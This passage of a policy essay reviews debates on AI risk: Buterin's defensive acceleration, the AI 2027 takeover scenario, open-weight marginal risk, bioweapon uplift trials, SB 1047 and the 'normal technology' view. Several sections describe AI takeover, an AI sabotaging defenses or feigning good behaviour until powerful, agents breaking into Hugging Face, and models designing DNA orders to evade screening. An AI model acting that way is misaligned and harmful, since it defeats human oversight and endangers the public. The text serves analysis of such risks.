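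In the interview, Buterin had warned that once somebody builds the machinery to stop AI worldwide, others will try to seize it for their own purposes. The soft pause partly addresses this problem because the signatories could switch everything off but couldn't spare their friends, approve particular uses or exempt an army that used the same hardware. He contrasts this with export controls, which rest on the assumption that one side can be trusted and the other can't. Ordinary computer owners would also find the weekly signature so annoying that they would resist any attempt to extend the system to their laptops.

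A pause that treats everyone equally would also restrict people who use AI for good purposes. Hospitals would lose tools that run in large data centers, and so would the security teams and vaccine researchers whose work d/acc is supposed to speed up. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could still achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. That may be true of installing air filters, but it is less plausible for defenses that depend on AI.

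A pause would not last long. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues give, developers would need only a ninth as much computation to get the same results after two years. A 90% cut would have left them with a tenth, so they would be almost back where they started. A 99% cut would hold them back for a little over four years, or longer if a lack of computing power also slowed their research. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now in about five years, and he describes both of his measures as stopgaps.

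The trigger would be warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophic damage. Buterin doesn't say how serious the signs would have to be, so the three signatories would have to judge for themselves. The chips would also have to be in place already, so governments would have to require them years in advance, while many people still doubted that anyone would ever need them.

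### Attacks that may have no defense

The cryptographer Wei Dai responded to Buterin's first essay by arguing that AI will probably speed up research in every field, and that a single field in which attackers have the advantage could be enough to cause human extinction. Buterin replied in the interview that strong defenses in one field can make up for weak ones in another. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but it isn't clear that war as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. That is a good answer for attacks that people can survive and recover from, but strong defenses in other fields wouldn't help against a virus that killed everyone.

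Bostrom's more general version of this worry, the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that technological progress will eventually produce something that almost certainly devastates civilization, unless governments become far better at preventing people from using it. An example would be a way for anyone to make an atomic bomb from kitchen supplies. Nielsen calls such inventions "recipes for ruin". He finds d/acc very sensible if none exist, but if some do, he thinks it is a good start that doesn't solve the main problem, because the only real protection would be for nobody to learn the recipe.

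Some people conclude that only constant surveillance could keep a vulnerable world safe. Buterin quotes a hypothetical scheme in which everyone wears a tag that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He objects that whoever ran it might become the greatest danger, and that a powerful AI could take it over. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves. This is a strong argument against surveillance, but it doesn't show that adequate defenses can be built. If a recipe for ruin exists, d/acc will fail, and looking for one to find out would be a terrible idea.

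Biology is the most worrying case. Wiblin pointed out that people can rewrite a computer program when an AI finds a flaw in it, but they can't rewrite the human body. Buterin's answer is to put protective machines between people and the danger. Air filters, for example, work against many different viruses without requiring any change to the body. They would not stop everything, but they would make attacks considerably harder.

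### Whether defense can arrive in time

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which developers create superhuman AI by 2027. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin wrote a response, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with his own objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

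Buterin expects AI to arrive later than the scenario does, but he accepted its dates for the sake of argument. He objected that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the most powerful AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second most powerful should at least be able to install sensors, lamps and filters.

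He estimated that better air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. His hypothetical plague, in which each person infects 18 others, would then infect only one new person per case and stop growing. But he gave a range of about 10 to 20 for the total reduction, and with a tenfold reduction each case would still infect 1.8 others. The calculation also assumes that each measure works equally well when the others are already in place.

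Buterin conceded that these measures would do nothing against mosquito-sized killer drones, and that even with them, a biological war against AI would be extremely dangerous. He aimed for deterrence rather than victory, reasoning that an AI already in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to dissuade it.

That works only if Consensus-1 does not control every police force and security system, cannot hack them all at once, and cannot persuade people that they need no protection. Buterin therefore wants local control of physical security, much safer software, and personal AI assistants that act in their owners' interests and warn them about manipulation. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumors is an early version of such an assistant.

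Kokotajlo agreed that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that defense has a better chance if AI takes longer to arrive. But he doubted that a friendly AI would be in second place. He thought the leading companies would by then have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business, and that a friendly AI even six months behind would probably lose. He also noted that societies prevent murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't practical.

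In the comments below the post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski pointed out that the defensive technology would come from AI. If all the best systems were on the same side, they could design defenses that didn't work. Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggested asking human experts to list the fifty most promising defenses and comparing their list with the AI's. An excellent idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that people would never agree on whether an omission was sabotage or a difference of opinion.

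If the most capable systems are all hostile, it is hard to see how anyone could trust a defense they design. The objection is much weaker against defenses people install earlier. An air filter installed in a school in 2026 will keep cleaning the air even if a later AI is hostile, as long as someone replaces it from time to time. So the danger that a superintelligence will sabotage defenses is a reason to build simple ones soon, but also to doubt that they will be enough.

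Buterin saw a case for slowing AI down as well as for building defenses. He thought superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty, and he favored a treaty on the most advanced hardware that would bind armies too. But he considered it more dangerous to help one well-meaning company or country win the race, because if its AI turned out to be hostile, nobody else would be strong enough to resist.

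### Who pays for defense

Even defenses that work may not get built. A restaurant owner who installs a good air filter also protects the customers' families and coworkers, who don't pay for it. This kind of safety is a public good, and markets usually provide too little of it. Nielsen points out that Covid vaccine makers captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He thinks d/acc has a serious gap because Buterin never explained how to change the market.

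There is a good deal of evidence that defense gets neglected. Buterin complained in the interview that governments had lost interest in vaccines and clean air by 2022, although many useful projects would need no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of public money at most. In the discussion of "AI 2027", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why, before AI-encouraged delusions became a problem, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them.

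Liability would help by making neglect expensive. Buterin also wants better ways to pay for public goods. For years he has promoted quadratic funding, in which a sponsor adds money to small donations. Each project is due the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is due (100 × √1)² = $10,000. If one person gives $100, it is due only (√100)² = $100. The sponsor then scales these amounts to fit the money available. The method favors projects that many people care about, but people can exploit it by donating under several identities. Well-known projects also tend to do better than equally useful obscure ones.

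The largest sum to reach d/acc projects so far came from Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency created as a joke. In 2021 its promoters gave Buterin a large share of the coins. He passed many of them on to CryptoRelief, a Covid charity in India, expecting it to get at most $25 million for them, but it got about $470 million. CryptoRelief spent more than half on the Covid response and medical infrastructure in India, and another part went to a fund called Balvi.

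Balvi funds work against Covid and other airborne diseases, and requires the projects to be open source. It has funded research on germ-killing ultraviolet light; air filters and monitors in India, Sri Lanka and the United States; the vaccine developers RaDVaC and PopVax; and EPIWATCH, which looks for signs of epidemics in public data. By 2025, Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and said several Balvi grantees had built successful businesses. This is encouraging, but it is not yet evidence that any city is better protected against a pandemic. He also acknowledged that the leading projects in most areas of d/acc were still proprietary.

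Private investors have also taken an interest. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator whose co-founder Matt Clifford helped lead the first AI Safety Summit, began a program for companies that build defensive technology. It paid the founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company, then spent another 12 weeks helping them raise money. This kind of funding suits products that someone will buy, such as security software, better than it suits clean air in public buildings.

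A popular label also attracts people who were going to build something else anyway. Nielsen notes that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive, and an AI company could easily say the same about its next model. Buterin says that when he publishes a post recommending something, Ethereum developers change perhaps 10% of what they do and describe the other 90% as part of his vision.

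## 2023 and 2024: open development and the test of marginal risk

Advocates of open development share Buterin's fear that AI will put a small group in charge of everyone else. They want developers to publish their models' weights (trained parameters). In May 2023, as warnings of extinction reached the White House and Downing Street, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) replied that, judging by history, the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

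Two months later, Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argued against strict licensing of AI models and surveillance of their use. He expected such rules to fail or backfire because they would concentrate power, which could undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment. He also distinguished between defending society and letting society defend itself. For example, suppose only five companies had a license to build models that find flaws in software. A hospital that wanted to check its own computers would have to buy the service from one of them, and a government could cut the hospital off by pressuring that company. If the weights were public, the hospital could run the model itself.

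Many advocates also think openness makes AI safer. Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepts that people can abuse open models but holds that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Its signatories called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

This argument borrows from open-source software, where a stranger can read the code, spot a mistake and send in a correction. It is weaker for AI, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, and a correction doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. But researchers can do experiments on published weights that they can't do on a closed model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies regularly retire their closed models, so nobody can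 repeat an earlier study. Answering some questions, such as where a model picked up a bias, also requires the training data, which few developers publish.

The economic argument for open weights is that most organizations can't afford to train a good model. Meta's Llama 2, an open model from 2023, took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialized chips, or about $6 million at $1.80 an hour. A small company can avoid this expense by adapting the published weights to its own business. If many companies do so, fewer products depend on the same model and share its flaws, the way computers around the world shared the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used processors. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will do much to reduce concentration in the chip industry, and note that hardly anyone has measured the economic benefits.

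### Six steps for judging a release

People who argued about the dangers of open models often compared them with different things. A model that gives accurate information about pandemic viruses sounds less alarming if the same information is on the web. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools such as web search or closed models. The 25 co-authors included Narayanan and employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which both had an interest in open models.

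Their method has six steps. One of the cases they work through is the use of image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent:

1. Describe the threat and who is behind it. The culprits are usually individuals or online groups, and they target people they know as well as celebrities.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. People have long made such pictures with Photoshop, and users of a single bot on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000 by 2020.
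3. List the existing defenses. The software runs on ordinary computers, so it is hard to stop people from making the pictures. Social networks can remove them, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Here there is plenty. Anyone can adapt an open model to produce pictures of a particular person, which takes much less skill than Photoshop, and users can easily get around its safeguards. Several real cases had already done clear harm.
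5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Many image models can run on an iPhone, so keeping them out of people's hands is generally not feasible. Authorities could still act against models that someone has adapted for this purpose, and against the distribution of the pictures.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Even if future models have good safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released, and some will share the results through encrypted or anonymous services.

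Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk in this case and that good defenses are hard to find. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for that, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. But they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between offense and defense, and developments in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption.

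They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from email fraud to bioweapons, and found six of them incomplete. None of the six could show, on its own, that open models had made society less safe, though that doesn't mean the studies were wrong.

A model's marginal risk can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose the chance of a certain attack is 1% a year without AI, 1.5% with closed models and 1.6% once an open model is available. The open model adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk with closed models, but AI as a whole has added 0.6. A developer who wants to publish the model will naturally prefer the smaller number.

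Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle whether to release a model. It includes no way to weigh the risks against the benefits, and it covers only dangers people have already thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over. Still, they advised governments to consider further measures only once research had shown a significant marginal risk, and to start with measures such as strengthening the likely targets of an attack.

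On this view, an adequate policy restricts a release only when there is evidence that the release adds a risk that defenses can't absorb, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the restriction. This standard rests on a forecast that a lack of information will rarely be the main thing stopping a criminal. No restriction is needed while careful comparisons find no added harm, but a comparison that finds a large effect would justify one.

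### Experiments on biological weapons

Biological weapons are the hardest case for this standard, since a single attack could kill millions of people. Researchers have tried to measure "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it.

The first controlled studies found little evidence that language models helped people plan biological attacks. In 2024 the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan an attack, some with a language model and the web and others with the web alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.64 for the difference between the two groups, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biologists and 50 students, some of whom could use a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. Biologists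 with the model scored 0.88 points higher out of ten for the accuracy of their plans, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Advocates of open models had good reason to cite these results at the time, but models have since improved so much that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

By 2025, AI could greatly help novices with written biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had done four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better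 alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them well. The participants did no laboratory work, so the study is good evidence about knowledge and planning but provides little evidence about laboratory skill.

The nonprofit Active Site tested laboratory skill directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience spent 39 four-hour sessions trying to learn techniques for making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and blocked AI for the other 76. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat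 better at keeping human cells alive (69% against 55%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Too few people succeeded for the trial to show that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

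*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports from the participants' chat records that the models often gave bad advice. This makes the result less reassuring, because many people had taken it as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, skill that comes only with practice. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) finished the task. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that new trials could find more uplift.

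Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological harm takes only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is a weak safeguard.

These numbers are not directly comparable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift in written tests and laboratory work, and recommends separate results for different kinds of attackers. A lone amateur can get information from AI but may still lack skill and equipment, whereas an organized group can divide the work. Most of the trials involve novices, partly because experts are difficult and expensive to recruit, but trained biologists may be the first to become dangerous with AI's help. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with the model and 0.37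 without it, although none of their plans looked fully workable.

Both of the large 2026 studies relied mainly on closed models and measured how much AI adds to the web, so they don't show the marginal risk of publishing weights. To measure that, researchers would have to compare an open model with its safeguards removed to closed models that still have theirs. The indirect evidence is mixed. Almost 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which suggests that closed models were not much of a barrier in 2025. But Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic found among Claude's users and blocked, which a developer can't do with downloaded copies of an open model.

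Before the American company Reflection AI released its first open model, Beam, in November 2026, it compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people without scientific training, ten with each model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user accounted for about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

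The low scores offer some support for that conclusion, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model adds to what people can already find on the web. The trial also shows how the choice of comparison can weaken the standard. If each new open model raised the risk by 5% over the last one, every developer could truthfully call the increase small, yet fifteen releases would more than double the risk.

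### When a release can't be undone

Critics of the marginal-risk standard object most strongly to its timing. A company that discovers a dangerous use of its closed model can block that use the same day. With an open model, the discovery comes too late because, as Kapoor and colleagues agree, nobody can revoke copies that people already have. Under a standard that requires evidence of harm, that evidence may therefore arrive only after the irreversible decision to release the model.

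The Active Site trial shows how long the wait can be. It took four people more than a year of work, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. The participants finished in August 2025, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, better models had replaced the ones they had used. The analysis of their chat records followed in November. Money is less of an obstacle than time, because the trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for the companies whose models it tested. METR thinks future trials could be quicker without being less rigorous.

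One reply from defenders of openness is that developers can gather much of the evidence before a release, by removing a model's safeguards and testing it while the weights are still private. This is a good answer for dangers people know to look for, and it would be better if governments paid for independent tests, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend. It doesn't help with abilities that users discover later.

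They can also point to defenses that work regardless of which model an attacker has. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, though these checks aren't a complete answer. In computer tests, Reflection AI had models design orders that would evade such screening, and a jury of AI models gave Kimi K3 an average score of 46% and Beam 28%. Nobody ordered any DNA, so it isn't clear that the designs would have worked. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) calls for several layers of defense before AI's ability to help make bioweapons becomes undeniable. People could support that whether or not they wanted to restrict open models.

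A third reply is that waiting would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool, and it may never end, because there will always be another study worth doing. A delay in one country would also achieve little if other countries publish similar models within months, as they did by 2026.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the possible disaster. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that kills 10 million people, and a year of study would reveal the danger in time. The expected loss from releasing the model immediately is 100,000 lives, and few models would save that many people by coming out a year sooner. For fraud or fake pictures, where the harm is serious but a society can recover and adjust, the same reasoning often favors release. But nobody knows whether the real probability of disaster is 1% or one in a million. A government that requires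 evidence before it restricts anything in effect treats unmeasured risks as close to zero.

### The NTIA's advice

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on open models, and the task went to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration. While the agency was collecting comments, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology published a joint letter urging "great caution" over any regulation of open models.

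NTIA (2024) considered three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and simply accepting or promoting openness. On July 30, 2024, it chose monitoring. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and stay ready to act, without restricting the weights of currently available systems. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the agency used a marginal risk analysis, which looks at the risk that open weights add rather than at the dangers of AI in general.

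NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict exactly how models will improve.

This was reasonable advice on the evidence of 2024, when the best trials had found no significant uplift. But being ready to act helps less with open weights than with most products, because a regulator can't recall a dangerous model once it has been released. It can only restrict the next model and strengthen defenses against the copies already in circulation. Monitoring works well if danger grows gradually, because regulators can then use early models to anticipate the risks of later ones.

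### California's SB 1047

The first major legislative fight over which of these standards to apply took place in California. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that developers would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes one of the requirements that developers would have had to meet before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely and promptly.

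The bill would not have stopped anyone from building a frontier model, but like proposals for a halt, it was based on the idea that developers should take precautions before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. People who apply the marginal-risk standard would object that a training budget of $100 million is not evidence of added risk.

The shutdown rule was especially awkward for open models. Kapoor and colleagues had already warned that developers of open models can't realistically take responsibility for what other people do with them. The rule covered only models that a developer directly controlled. This spared open developers the impossible duty of shutting down downloaded copies, but it also meant that the rule offered no protection against those copies, which worried critics of open weights most.

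The industry was divided. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, amid concern that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Wiener made some concessions. An early version would have created a state department to enforce the rules, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that a smaller Board of Frontier Models replaced it. The lobbying continued anyway, partly because the bill would have set a de facto national standard without a federal law, as Brice's *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) points out.

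Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom mainly objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous.

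He was right that cost is a poor measure of danger, as DeepSeek's cheap and capable model soon showed. But his argument supports a broader law at least as well as it supports no law. A rule based on what models can do would have covered dangerous small models and exempted harmless large ones, though it would have required testing that was still at an early stage in 2024.

In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity that left everyone less safe. He wanted the state to adopt safeguards "before a catastrophe occurs". He added that the debate had at least forced the major AI companies to be specific about their safety measures.

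## April 2025: the forecast behind AI as normal technology

The debate over SB 1047 brought together people who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, but those who feared one had a much older and larger body of theory. In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out to correct that imbalance.

"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. It forecasts that AI will transform the economy on a similar scale, but over decades, with people in control throughout and harms much like those of earlier technologies. The paper presents this as the median outcome and doesn't try to predict what comes after it, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have planned for computers.

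### Why a better model doesn't quickly change the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages and argue that each has its own speed limit:

1. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Computing power is expensive, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades.
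2. Innovation means turning a method into a product. The product has to be reliable as well as capable, and developers often can't make it reliable without trying it in the real world.
3. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. People have to change their habits and learn what the product does badly.
4. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads through a society. It may require new kinds of organization, new professional norms or new laws.

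In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. Language models came first, then code editors that use them, and then people began making simple apps for themselves. The last stage might be software tailored to each person.

Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, its benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Steam-powered factories had arranged their machines around a central drive shaft, and an owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else saved little. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and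 trained them. Each industry had to work this out by trial and error. An insurance company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its old forms and approvals would likewise gain little.

Where mistakes are dangerous, progress can stall much earlier. Epic's sepsis tool, which used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, looked accurate when the company tested it. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at nine o'clock, and the diagnosis enters the patient's record at noon, a program tested on that record can "predict" the diagnosis at eleven from the antibiotic order. But a hospital needs the warning before the doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no antibiotic order. In hospitals, the tool also overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

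Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this explain why institutions are slow to trust complex AI with important decisions. They had studied about 50 kinds of software that predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods.

"AI as Normal Technology" also compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because their mistakes, unlike AlphaZero's, can kill people.

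Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who had published "AI 2027" two weeks before the essay, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, which suggests that self-driving cars took two decades because today's AI learns inefficiently from experience. Future AI may learn much faster, so self-driving cars are a doubtful guide to how long the next product will take. Faster learning would not remove every delay, though, since a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter who designed the drug.

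### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think many warnings about superintelligence start from a misleading scale, on which humans stand above other animals and AI will soon stand far above humans. In their view, power matters instead, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another of these tools.

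Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. Loss of control would require a capable system to acquire a lot of power and then use it against people's wishes. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep such a system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power.

A company that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers can let the agent prepare payments but not change bank details, require an employee to approve large sums, and hold every payment for a day so that somebody can cancel it. Engineers already use such measures with ordinary software and machinery, and the measures work even if nobody knows the agent's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking. They expect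 more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They think companies will keep control mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

All this depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. That has already happened in chess, where a grandmaster working with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that few important tasks will turn out like chess. In particular, they don't expect AI to do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

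The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of what is possible should be exactly the current level of human ability, any more than the fastest runner's speed is the speed of light. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that human ability isn't fixed, since better tools also make their users more capable. They are right, but this is little comfort if the human in a human-AI team contributes almost nothing, as in chess.

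Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree that limiting an AI's access is valuable while its abilities are close to human. They compare relying on such limits against a far more capable AI to relying on a good password when the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, is after you. Spy agencies secure their computers, but they also put great effort into checking whether their staff are loyal.

### Five kinds of risk

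Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the companies that build and use AI should prevent accidents, and that regulators should step in where the market gives a company too little reason to be careful. A harder case is a company so large that its mistake affects everyone, for example if its agent runs nearly all consumer devices and destroys the data on them.

"AI as Normal Technology" treats arms races as an old problem. Competition led steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers to neglect safety, until regulation made them bear more of the cost of the harm. Among self-driving car companies, the careful ones have done better. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media turned out worse, partly because it is hard to prove that a company's feed caused a particular harm.

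They are less worried about a race between countries, because the victims of unsafe AI would mostly live in the country that allowed it. They note that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, didn't set off an arms race. The essay excludes military AI, which is a large gap because the AI Futures Project counts armed forces, governments and AI companies as the three groups whose adoption matters most.

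Misuse is difficult to prevent inside a model because a request often doesn't show how the output will be used. The same persuasive email could be used in an advertising campaign or a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defenses where attacks arrive, using spam filters, browsers that block fake websites, and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials.

In the classic story about misalignment, an AI asked for paperclips seizes the world's resources to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody would give such a system that much power, because it would already have failed at something smaller. If a robot sent to the store for paperclips stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. A cleverer system might pretend to behave well until it was powerful enough to stop. They regard this deception as an important engineering problem and expect developers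 to get better at detecting it by examining a system's internals and using other AI to help.

*AI as Normal Technology* assumes that AI can do serious harm only after someone has trusted it with an important job. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) addressed such cases two months later.

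If the forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" is right, slow social harms matter most. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality even though people kept control of the machines. The paper predicts that AI will do serious harm of this kind but is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

### Speculative risks and probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because they think it depends on assumptions about AI that researchers can test, so research could settle whether the danger is real. The same was true of the asteroid that seemed in 2025 to have a chance of hitting the earth. Unless someone intervened, it was either going to hit or not, so the true chance was always 0% or 100%. The chance of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly depends on choices that people haven't made yet.

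The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Someone who knew the whole future would also give nuclear war a chance of 0% or 100%, and forecasters also disagree widely about its likelihood. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors add that a risk can be speculative and still urgent. In early 2020, many people dismissed the risk of a global pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the new coronavirus would spread.

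The asteroid comparison is also less reassuring than it seems. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, and measuring an asteroid doesn't bring it closer. AI researchers may not settle the question before someone builds a dangerous system, and some of the evidence may come only from building one.

Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly to estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because nobody has past cases or a precise model to base the estimate on. They therefore reject, for AI catastrophe, the usual way of deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster, which is to multiply its cost by its probability. By that calculation, preventing a $10 trillion disaster that has a 1% chance of happening is worth up to $100 billion.

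"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the other numbers needed to weigh a restriction on AI are just as unreliable. Nobody can measure the benefits people lose when a government restricts AI. A restriction might even make disaster more likely, for example by leaving everyone dependent on a few models with the same flaws. The result also depends on moral views, such as how much weight to give people who may never be born.

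But a government has to decide anyway. If it turns down a $10 billion measure that would certainly prevent the $10 trillion disaster, it is acting as if the chance of that disaster were below 0.1%, even if nobody states that number. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply would be that no measure is certain to prevent it, which is why they look for policies that help under many forecasts.

### Adoption and productivity

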